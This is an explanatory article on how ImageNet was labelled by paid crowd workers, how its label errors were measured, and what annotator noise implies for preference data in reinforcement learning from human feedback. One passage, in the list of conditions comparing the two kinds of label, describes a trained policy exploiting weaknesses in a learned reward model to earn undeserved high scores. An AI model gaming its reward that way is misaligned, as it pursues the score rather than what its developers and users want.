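# Crowdsourced piecework labelling and the ImageNet precedent: what annotator error rates imply for human feedback used to train AI

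## How paid crowd labelling works and where human feedback enters training

Crowdsourced piecework labelling means paying people per completed task, through an open online marketplace, to label data. Developers then train a machine-learning system on the labelled examples. After training on enough photographs labelled "husky", the system can pick out huskies in unlabelled photographs. The best-known dataset made this way is ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs that tens of thousands of anonymous workers checked one category at a time.

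The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also pay people to read two outputs of a model and say which is better. They then train the model to produce the kind of output people chose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, lists image classification among tasks that tend to be objective and "which response is better?" among those that tend to be subjective. Anyone can check an ImageNet label by looking at the photograph again, but it is much less obvious how to check a preference.

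### The marketplace

ImageNet's makers found their workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that the service opened in 2005 and at one time connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) gives September 30, 2026 as the date of its permanent closure.

A requester, meaning anyone with work to give out, divides a job into pieces small enough for one person to finish in a web browser. Amazon calls these pieces Human Intelligence Tasks. In Amazon's example, a project to categorise 10,000 images becomes 10,000 tasks, and hundreds of workers can work on them at the same time. For each task, the requester writes a description, sets a reward (typically a few cents) and a time limit, and decides how many different workers may do it. The requester can also limit a task to workers in a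 certain place, or to those who did well on the requester's earlier tasks.

Workers see a list of available tasks, with the reward and time allowed for each, and can preview a task before deciding whether to accept it. Amazon warns that workers will skip a task if the reward looks too small for the effort. A worker who accepts a task gets an exclusive claim on one copy of it, completes it and submits the answer.

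The requester receives an answer and an identifier. Amazon's *How Mechanical Turk tasks are rendered* shows the identifier as a string of letters and digits that the platform adds to the task's web address. The requester then approves or rejects the work. Approval releases the reward, and work counts as approved if the requester doesn't respond within a set time (30 days under the platform's standard policy). Rejection leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating, which can affect their access to later tasks, as CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers* explains.

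Requesters pay for labels because they do not already have the right answers, so when they approve work they can usually tell only whether it looks done. One remedy, which ImageNet relied on heavily, is to give the same task to several people and compare their answers.

### ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues set out in *ImageNet* (2009) to illustrate most of the roughly 80,000 noun concepts in WordNet, a database that arranges groups of English synonyms in a hierarchy (husky, working dog, dog, and so on up to mammal). They collected candidate photographs from image search engines. Workers read a definition and marked the candidates that matched it, and the project kept an image only if enough workers voted for it. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

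The marketplace made labelling ImageNet feasible. In a talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Fei-Fei Li (2010), one of the dataset's creators, estimated the work for 40,000 concepts with 10,000 candidate images each. At two images a second, having three people check each image would take a total of 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. A thousand people could share that work and finish in a week. The project drew on 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010, according to *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei Li and Deng, 2017).

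ImageNet mattered mostly because of a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories with about 1.2 million training images. Each program could name five categories per image, and the organisers counted an error if none of the five matched the recorded label. In 2012 a large neural network from a University of Toronto team won with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a year nearly all entrants had switched to neural networks, and the winning error rate eventually fell from 28% in 2010 to about 3%. Much of the later confidence in training large networks on large, cheaply labelled collections goes back to the 2012 result.

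### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, which requires a formula for the reward. Nobody has a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer, so RLHF estimates one from human judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and pick the better clip. Each choice took three to five seconds. The researchers estimated a reward formula from these choices and trained the system on it. Most of the tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

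Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and documented their procedure closely. Annotators first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which gave them a starting model.

Next, for each of some 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine sampled outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a single ranking yields many preference labels, each recording which of two outputs the annotator judged better. Unlike Mechanical Turk's anonymous crowd, the annotators were about 40 contractors whom the researchers hired through Upwork and Scale AI based on a screening test. The researchers gave them detailed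 instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

The third step turns comparisons into scores. A reward model is a second neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, and the researchers adjust it until its numbers fit the annotators' choices. To do so they need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If output A has score $r_A$ and output B has score $r_B$, then

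$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula puts the chance that the labeller prefers A at 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The chance is one half when the gap is 0 and 0.95 when it is 3. Adding 10 to every score would not change the chance, because it depends only on the gap. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives the odds of a win.

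Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over all the labels. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice, so less probable choices get larger penalties. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B.

When A's score is 1 higher than B's, this model predicts that about 27 labels in 100 will favour B, and none of them has to be a mistake. They could come from people whose choice varies from one time to the next, or from a population in which a steady 27% prefer B. The formula and the fitted scores are the same in both cases.

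Christiano and colleagues accounted separately for annotator error. They assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one option is clearly better. Under that assumption, the probability of choosing A becomes 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry probability plus 0.05, and it cannot exceed 95%. This makes the fit less sensitive to a stray label. When the predicted rewards differ by 5, a label favouring the lower-scored output adds a loss of 5.0 under the plain formula but only 2.9 under the adjusted one. RLHF therefore allowed for annotator error from its early days, though the 10% rate was assumed rather than measured among the contractors.

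In the last step the language model itself changes. It produces an output for a prompt, the reward model scores the output, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 further prompts here, with no human labels at all. They also subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of the starting model:

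$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the probability that each version of the model gives to the output, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Developers can repeat the process with fresh comparisons of the improved model's outputs, or they can use one fixed set of comparisons throughout.

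The method's evaluation, like its training, relied on the preferences of hired annotators, and by that measure it worked well. Annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. A separate group of annotators who had supplied no training data favoured the new models at about the same rate.

Paid comparison is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers on data work platforms do for the company. The labelling workforce is now more mixed than ImageNet's was. Eckman and colleagues list crowd workers, domain experts such as doctors and lawyers, graduate students, and language models that do the labelling.

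### Two inferences from ImageNet

People draw opposite lessons from ImageNet about human feedback. Optimists note that neural networks learned to recognize objects from labels made by low-paid crowd workers, even though the labels contained many mistakes, and conclude that noisy human feedback will be good enough. Pessimists argue that if people could not reliably tell whether a photograph shows a Burmese cat, their judgments of two long answers to a medical or legal question must be much worse.

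An early experiment by Deng and colleagues gives limited support to both the hopeful and the gloomy readings of label noise. They shrank photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, found the 100 stored images most similar to a test image, and chose its category by a vote among their labels. They ran this once on the raw search-engine results and once on the images the workers had accepted. Earlier work by other researchers had already got reasonable results from very noisy collections with this simple method, but the cleaned images did better. The noise in the raw set came from search engines, and crowd workers removed it. The experiment is therefore evidence that their work was worth paying for, but it provides little evidence about how their own remaining errors affect a neural network.

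Both inferences apply a number from one kind of label to the other. Both depend on the same four conditions holding for each kind of label, or at least failing in the same way.

- A correct answer exists. Without one, "noisy" and "worse" have nothing to refer to. A breed expert could settle the question of the Burmese cat. For preference labels the answer can depend on the instructions: Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same pair of outputs could have had a different winner on the two occasions.

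- Annotators err independently of one another. Three people who are each right 80% of the time, and who slip on different items, produce a majority that is right about 90% of the time. If all three fall for the same thing, the majority is right 80% of the time and the extra two wages bought nothing. An error rate per person therefore settles little about the finished data until one knows how the errors combine.

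- Somebody collects enough votes. An ImageNet label is the outcome of several people's votes on one image. In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues each record holds a single person's choice, and any averaging happens later, across different pairs, when the reward model is fitted to all of them. Setting a raw preference label beside a finished ImageNet label compares an ingredient with a product.

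- The learner tolerates the errors that remain. An image classifier that has picked up a wrong label misnames some photographs. In RLHF a second system searches for whatever the reward model scores highly, and an output with an undeserved high score is exactly what such a search can turn up. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty on drift to limit this, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A level of noise that is harmless to a classifier may not be harmless here.

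## How ImageNet turned votes from anonymous workers into labels

### From search results to votes

Image search engines return only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so Deng and colleagues needed many queries to fill an ImageNet category. They started with WordNet's synonyms for the category and added broader terms from its definition. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. Only about 10% of image search results matched the category, so the workers' job was mostly to reject images. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would contain about 1,000 usable images, enough to meet the project's target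 of 500 to 1,000 per category.

Workers got a category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, then answered yes or no for each candidate image. Objects counted even if they were partly hidden, in a group or in a cluttered scene, because Deng and colleagues wanted varied pictures. Workers didn't have to name anything, so someone who would never have come up with the word "whippet" could still answer by reading the definition. Yes-or-no answers are also easy to count, whereas free descriptions of the same dog might not match.

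Deng and colleagues expected some workers to make mistakes or ignore the instructions, and even careful workers to disagree about the subtler categories. In their example, six randomly chosen workers judged whether each of three photographs contained a Burmese cat. All six said yes to one photograph, four said yes to another, and three said yes to the last, so a single worker's answer about the last photograph would have been no better than a random guess.

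### The confidence table

Their remedy was to accept an image only on a convincing majority, and to let the data decide how large a majority had to be. For each category they drew a random sample of the candidates and had at least 10 people vote on every image in it. From these votes they worked out how probable it was that an image was good, given any short tally of yes and no votes. These are the values they published for two categories:

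| Votes so far | Cat | Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Workers then voted on each of the category's remaining images until the tally reached a preset level of confidence. If that level is 0.95, a cat picture is accepted after two yes votes, but a Burmese cat picture with three yes votes and no dissent is only at 0.90 and needs more voters.

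Two yes votes put the odds that a picture shows a cat at about 32 to 1, but the odds that it shows a Burmese cat at only about 5 to 1. The second vote multiplied the odds by nearly six for the cat and by a little over two for the Burmese cat. If each further yes vote doubled the odds, a Burmese cat would need five in a row to reach the 0.97 that an ordinary cat reaches with two. Deng and colleagues also suggest five voters for Burmese cats.

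A no vote roughly cancels a yes vote. After two yes votes and one no, the confidence that a picture shows a cat is 0.85, the same as after a single yes. For a Burmese cat, it is 0.68, compared with 0.69 after a single yes. The project has therefore paid for three votes to reach about the same confidence as one yes vote gives.

Deng and colleagues mention no outside expert at this stage, so a sampled image in this table presumably counted as "good" if its ten or more voters approved it. In that case, the table measures how well two or three votes predict the result of ten or more, and it cannot reveal a mistake that most of those voters made.

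For some categories, no image ever won a majority, and Deng and colleagues concluded that these categories are hard to illustrate with pictures. The project could be strict because wrongly rejecting a good picture did little harm when there were thousands of other candidates. The 99.7% accuracy that Deng and colleagues report therefore covers only the accepted images. Russakovsky and colleagues used the same voting procedure for the images in the yearly contest.

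### Why voting can replace supervision

A supervisor who checks a worker's answers has to know the right answers or work them out again, but someone can count votes without doing either. If workers' mistakes are scattered across different images, several workers are unlikely to be wrong about the same one.

Suppose each person is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and an odd number $n$ of people vote. The majority is wrong when more than half of them are:

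$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} e^k (1-e)^{n-k}$$

With three voters, the probability that the majority is wrong is $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$, where the first term is the chance that exactly two people are wrong and the second is the chance that all three are. At an error rate of 16% per person, the terms are 0.065 and 0.004, so the majority is wrong about 7% of the time. With five voters this falls to about 3%, and with seven to about 1.5%. Voting can therefore produce accurate labels from workers a supervisor would consider poor, without anyone having to identify who was wrong.

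Collecting all three votes every time is wasteful, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two people agree. At a 16% error rate, two people disagree about 27% of the time, so stopping once two votes match takes 2.27 votes per image on average and gives the same labels as always collecting three. ImageNet's confidence threshold saves money in the same way, and it also collects more votes for hard categories.

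The benefit of voting disappears quickly as the question gets harder. When each voter has a 40% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is still wrong 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. It takes about fifty voters to bring that down to 7%, which three voters achieve when their individual error rate is 16%. At 50%, voting doesn't help. Above 50%, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At 60%, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

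### Estimating each worker's reliability without an answer key

ImageNet's table allows categories to differ in difficulty but gives every worker's vote the same weight. A much older method does the reverse. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers patient records, where different doctors may record different things about the same patient. It shows how to estimate each doctor's error rate even though nobody knows the true answer.

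The method rests on a simple observation. If the true answers were known, anyone could count how often each annotator got them wrong. If the error rates were known, anyone could use them to work out the most probable true answers. Neither is known, so the algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Take a provisional answer for each item, for instance the majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers. For each possible true answer, estimate how often this annotator gives each label. Estimate too how common each answer is overall.
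3. Use these estimates to recompute the probability of every possible answer for every item, so that reliable annotators now count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure way" of finding the best-fitting estimates.

The result can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, of which category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 the other 80%. Two annotators vote for category 1. One of them gives that label to 75% of the items that really belong there but also to 40% of those that don't, and the other to 65% and 30%. A more reliable annotator votes for category 2, a label this person gives to 80% of true category 2 items and only 10% of the others. The probabilities multiply:

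$$\text{category 1: } 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975$$

$$\text{category 2: } 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.0768$$

Dividing each by their sum gives category 2 a probability of 89%, although it lost the vote two to one. This is partly because category 2 is more common, but it would still have a probability of 66% if the categories were equally common.

The method handles some kinds of bad work well. If an annotator clicks "yes" nine times out of ten whatever the picture shows, their yes is as likely for a wrong picture as for a right one, so it doesn't affect the estimated label. An annotator who says yes too readily, but still more often to the right pictures, remains useful because the estimates correct for that bias. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the method fails if too many annotators reliably give the wrong answer, because the labels alone can't separate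 them from the honest ones.

The calculation also treats annotators' mistakes as independent once the true answer is given, a limit that matters for human feedback. If everybody makes the same mistake, they all agree, and the algorithm rates them all as reliable. It also needs items that several people have labelled. Passonneau and Carpenter had people choose which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence. They collected labels from up to 25 crowd workers for each item, and still paid less than half of what the conventional approach with trained annotators had cost.

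### How many non-experts match an expert

In 2008, few people had measured the error rate of Mechanical Turk workers. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) took five language tasks with existing expert labels and bought ten crowd labels for each item. They paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels.

The best-known result comes from a task in which people rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Snow and colleagues averaged the ratings of one to ten workers and measured how closely each average tracked the experts' ratings. They compared this with how closely a single expert tracked the other experts. On average, it took four workers to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and even ten fell slightly short for fear.

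The finding that four non-experts equal one expert is an average over questions that behave very differently, as labelling cats and labelling Burmese cats do. Quality here means agreement with other experts, which is probably the best measure available for the emotional content of a headline.

Other tasks in the study did have firm answers. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority vote of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time. That is slightly below the rate at which experts agreed with each other on parts of the same material, which was 91% to 96%. When workers chose which sense of "president" a passage used, the crowd disagreed with the experts' answer on only one of 177 examples, by nine votes to one. The crowd was right in that case, because the experts' answer had wrongly marked the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

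Snow and colleagues also tried weighting the votes by each worker's accuracy, which they estimated from a small set of items with known answers. This is simpler than Dawid and Skene's method but requires an answer key. In the most basic version, a worker with accuracy $a$ gets the weight $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% worker narrowly outvotes five 60% workers. Using a somewhat fuller version, Snow and colleagues raised accuracy by about four percentage points on the sentence task and by 3.4 on a task about the order of events.

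### How many people judge each preference

Preference data mostly lack the repeated votes that all these methods need. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, state that a single contractor labelled most of their comparisons because of cost. The 36 comparisons produced by one ranking of nine outputs do not make up for this, because they all reflect one person's view of one prompt. If that person misread the prompt, the mistake can affect all 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were separate pieces of evidence, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) after seeing the data once. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each ranking together.

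In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had a single worker judge each pair of replies. Crowd workers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose which of two possible replies to continue with. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The worker who asked the question was the natural judge, and nobody else was in the chat. The researchers explicitly preferred many varied comparisons to a smaller set with more checking, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would compensate for the lighter checking. The crowd was fairly small, and early in the project some 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. Instead of collecting second opinions, the researchers let workers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, and left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

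Some later datasets do collect several judgments:

- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four judgments each. Two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).
- HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per pair, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, report. They do not compare the outputs directly. Each gives every output a score, which *HelpSteer2* (2024) defines from 0 ("not useful or helpful at all") to 4, and the difference between two scores serves as the preference.
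- HelpSteer3 also has several annotators per comparison. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, list it with MultiPref and HelpSteer2 among the datasets in which a substantial share of comparisons get split votes.

These are exceptions that researchers seek out. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which studies disagreement, sought datasets with at least two judgments per output, but one of its sources had a single labeller for most comparisons. In the *ResponseRank* experiments, the researchers had four votes for every MultiPref pair and discarded three at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a record normally consists of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, which leaves no room for a vote tally.

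The time each judgment takes explains much of this. A worker can check a photograph in about half a second, whereas a comparison may involve reading two long answers. ImageNet's makers faced a similar problem when they wanted workers to draw a tight box around each object, which takes far longer than answering yes or no, so they didn't use voting for that job. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, one worker drew a box, another checked it, and another checked that no object had been missed. The system included images with known answers to test the checkers. In an evaluation on 2,000 images, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate. But this works because checking a box is much quicker than drawing one. Checking somebody's choice between two answers saves little time, because the checker has to read both answers and could then vote instead.

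### What a single vote gives up

Collecting only one vote per pair can be reasonable. With 30,000 votes, a project can label 10,000 pairs three times each or 30,000 pairs once, and the larger set covers more prompts and more kinds of answer. The errors can still average out, because the reward model is fitted to all the comparisons at once. If it treats a thousand pairs as alike, one vote on each averages out errors about as well as a thousand votes on one pair.

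Snow and colleagues found some evidence that single crowd labels can train a program better than one expert's labels can. They trained a simple program to predict the emotions in headlines, using either one expert's ratings or a single crowd rating per headline. The crowd-trained program did better on average for five of the seven ratings. They suggest that every individual, experts included, has a strong bias, and that single labels from many people mix these biases. The experiment was small, with 100 training headlines, and all the predictions were weak.

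However, averaging across pairs only works for what the pairs have in common. Thousands of comparisons can show that people like clear structure or dislike rudeness, even if many of the individual labels are wrong. They help much less with a false date in one answer about a treaty. If the only person who reads that pair misses the error, there may be no similar pairs to offset the wrong label. A second or third reader might have caught it.

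A single vote also doesn't show how close the question was. A vote for A can leave the same record whether everyone would choose A or only 55% would. Without a tally, nobody can build a confidence table to find the pairs that need more votes, as ImageNet did when it collected more votes for Burmese cats. Dawid and Skene's method also can't be used, at least in its original form, because no two people have answered the same question. Researchers can still count how often each annotator disagrees with the fitted reward model, but an annotator who notices errors that the others miss will look unreliable by that measure.

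Collecting more votes does not solve this if the tally is then discarded. Zhang and colleagues note that it is standard to reduce several votes to the majority's choice before training. They found that reward models trained on such labels predicted about equally decisive preferences whether annotators had agreed or disagreed. Training on every individual vote did not fix the problem.

Fang and colleagues instead record the share of votes. If three of four annotators prefer A, the label is 0.75 instead of 1. In a Bradley-Terry model trained on a single pair, a label of 1 means the penalty keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's, so training keeps widening the gap. With a label of 0.75, the penalty is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is also 0.75, which corresponds to a score gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Fang and colleagues point out that this still expresses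 disagreement only as a smaller gap in score.

Preference datasets can also discard disputed pairs, as ImageNet discarded disputed images. According to Zhang and colleagues, the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement. But a preference dataset that copied ImageNet too closely here would lose more than it gained.

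## How many ImageNet labels are wrong, and what counts as wrong

ImageNet kept a picture only if a convincing majority of workers voted for its label, so its finished labels should be more accurate than the workers' individual votes. Published error rates for the contest images range from 0.3% to about 12%, and one way of counting gives almost 16%.

The 0.3% and 12% figures describe nearly the same material. For the contest on 1,000 categories, the organisers collected 150,000 images beyond the training set, using the same kind of search and the same voting procedure, and split them at random. They kept the labels of 100,000 images secret, as a test set for judging the entries, and published the labels of the other 50,000, the validation set, so that researchers could measure their own programs. Because the split was random, the share of wrong labels should be about the same in both sets,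 so the gap between the two figures must come mostly from how people checked the labels.

### The creators' check

Russakovsky and colleagues rely on two checks. In the first, a new group of people judged whether the images in 80 sampled categories of mammals and vehicles had the right label, which produced the 99.7% figure for the full collection. In the second, the researchers looked through 1,500 images from the contest's test set and found 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%. Five errors are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, but not with 12%, which would have produced around 180.

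The researchers used the same 1,500 images to measure how well a person can identify the contents of contest images. An annotator who had practised on 500 other images chose up to five categories for each picture from the full list of 1,000, with 13 sample photographs beside each name, taking about a minute per image. The annotator's choices omitted the recorded label for 5.1% of the images, compared with 6.8% for the program that won the contest in 2014. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and missed the recorded label for 12.0% of them. Both people labelled 204 of the images and both missed the recorded label on only five, two of which the researchers attributed to a problem with the label itself.

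The first annotator missed the recorded label on about 76 images, yet the researchers found only about 5 wrong labels in the whole sample. They attributed 28 of the misses to fine distinctions between similar dogs, birds, monkeys or snakes, 12 to pictures with several objects, and 18 to the annotator not realising that a category was on the list. In those 18 cases, the label usually clearly fitted once someone had pointed it out. People who see a label before the picture will accept many labels that they would never have come up with. A non-specialist who looks again at a terrier can rarely show that the recorded breed is wrong.

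### A question that hides the alternatives

ImageNet's workers could only accept or reject the label already supplied by the search query for each image. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) tested how well this yes-or-no check filters out wrong labels.

The researchers took 10,000 validation images, ten from each category, and listed possible labels for each one. These were the recorded label and the top five guesses from each of ten image classifiers, which came to about 14 labels per image after removing duplicates. The researchers then asked Mechanical Turk workers ImageNet's question about each label separately. A worker saw one definition above a grid of 48 pictures, ticked every picture that contained the object, and earned $0.20. Nine workers judged each grid. At least five pictures in every grid already had the label in question, and the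 researchers discarded the work of people who missed most of these.

For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the recorded one, and for more than 70%, they did so at least half as often. Some of these images contain two objects, so both labels can be right. But workers also accepted up to ten labels for images in which they saw only one object.

In a second experiment, other workers saw an image's most plausible labels side by side and picked the one that described its main object. They settled on far fewer labels, which means much of the earlier confusion came from how the question was asked. Their choice matched the recorded label for about 80% of the images.

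A unanimous vote can produce a wrong label. The ImageNet contest includes 24 breeds of terrier. Suppose a search for one breed returns a photograph of another. A worker reads a description of a small, rough-coated dog, sees one in the photograph and says yes, and the next two workers do the same. They would probably have approved the other breed's label too if the photograph had turned up in a search for that breed. The search query therefore determines the label, and the vote does little more than remove pictures that don't show a small, rough-coated dog.

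The 40% figure may be somewhat too high, because the images had already passed a vote on their recorded labels. Some passed by luck, so new workers will tend to agree with those labels less often than the first group did. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the analysis with only five workers per grid, which should have made this problem worse, but the results hardly changed.

Search queries can also make labels more accurate. Workers could not tell certain pairs of categories apart, but classifiers trained on the labels could, so those labels must contain information that the workers did not have. Tsipras and colleagues think the search results were accurate in these cases. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, make a similar point about animals, whose original labels indirectly draw on expert websites, such as breeders' pages. For other pairs, even the best classifiers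 did no better than chance, probably because the search engines had mixed the two kinds of picture together and the workers could not separate them.

### Checking the labels a network doubts

Checking 50,000 images by hand is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to choose which ones to check. The algorithm compares the recorded labels with the probabilities that ResNet-50, a standard neural network, assigned to each category, and estimates how often images of one category have the label of another. For example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player. The estimates add up to an expected number of wrong labels, here 5,440. The algorithm then flags that many images, starting with those where the network's probability for another category most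 exceeds its probability for the recorded one.

Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged image alongside sample pictures of two categories, the recorded one and the one the network predicted. They said whether the image showed the first, the second, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose only the recorded category.

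| Workers' verdict | Images | Share of the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label is right | 2,524 | 5.0% |
| Network's label is right instead | 1,428 | 2.9% |
| Both objects are present | 597 | 1.2% |
| Neither object is present | 293 | 0.6% |
| No majority | 598 | 1.2% |

The last four rows add up to 2,916 images, or 5.83%. ImageNet's instructions were to accept a picture containing the object, whatever else was in it, so the 597 labels in the "both" row are correct under that rule. Without them the rate is 4.6%. If a label counts as wrong only when a majority agrees that the object is missing, 1,721 images remain, or 3.4%.

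Nobody checked the 44,560 images that the algorithm did not flag, so 5.83% is a lower bound on the rate of errors these workers could recognise. The workers came from the same marketplace as ImageNet's and knew no more about snakes or terriers, although they saw two categories at once. Northcutt and colleagues also admit that a correction was sometimes wrong even when all five workers agreed.

### Labelling the whole set again

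The most thorough relabelling so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. The researchers trained seven people, who labelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. The group included dog and car enthusiasts, but nobody with professional knowledge of the harder categories.

Each annotator worked on a group of related categories. Before labelling, they looked through the pictures in each category, read up on the subject and wrote a working definition in a shared table. They drew a box around every object from the 1,000 categories that stood out at first sight. Software suggested five boxes and twenty likely categories for each image, which the annotators could accept or ignore. When they were unsure about an animal, they consulted iNaturalist, a website with photographs that experts have identified. The researchers regularly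 gave the same images to several annotators to compare their work, and discussed doubtful cases in a group chat.

The results divide the validation set as follows:

| Valid labels found in the image | Recorded label is among them | Recorded label is not |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | – | 1,886 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 images, the "about 12%" that Volkov and colleagues report. This total includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories.

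Several labels are valid for 33.3% of the images, but it would be a mistake to count these images as errors, because the recorded label is one of the valid ones for 92% of them. Whether such a label is correct depends on whether it has to name the main object or just something in the picture. Tsipras and colleagues asked workers for the main object in 2,156 images that showed more than one, and for 650 of these, most workers named something other than the recorded label. One such category is the pickelhaube, a spiked helmet, which often appears in photographs with a military uniform. If the label has to name the main object, those 650 images would add 6.5 percentage points to the error rate in that sample.

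The number of valid labels also depends on how hard people look. At first, ReImageNet's annotators tried to mark every visible object. They zoomed in on socks and car wheels only a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only from the surroundings, and the results depended on each person's patience. The researchers then limited the task to objects that a viewer notices immediately. Earlier audits had found several valid labels in about 15% to 22% of images. A more thorough search raises the share of images with several valid labels but can lower the error rate, because the recorded label counts as right if anyone finds its object anywhere in the image.

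Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the software's suggestions may have influenced ReImageNet's annotators, and that an error in a shared definition affects every image in that category. A second round of checking was still under way when they published, though they expected only minor changes.

### Why the recounts disagree

Figures in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) explain part of the gap between Northcutt's 5.83% and ReImageNet's 12%. ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of these have a wrong label by ReImageNet's standard, which is about 7% of the whole set. The paper puts the overall rate of wrong labels at 11.1%, slightly below 12%, because it leaves out images that the annotators were unsure about and treats duplicate categories as the same. More than a third of the wrong labels are therefore on images where the network's prediction matches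 the label, so an algorithm that looks for disagreement between the two can't find them.

Beyer and colleagues carried out another full reassessment, known as ReaL. Six classifiers suggested labels for each image. If all six agreed with the recorded label, as they did for about half of the images, the researchers kept it without human review. Five crowd workers reviewed each remaining image, with up to eight possible labels shown at once. They were asked to answer yes or no to a label only if they were 95% sure, and otherwise "maybe". The researchers combined the answers using Dawid and Skene's method. Because they did not trust crowd workers to recognise animals, they added the recorded label as a sixth vote for images in animal categories.

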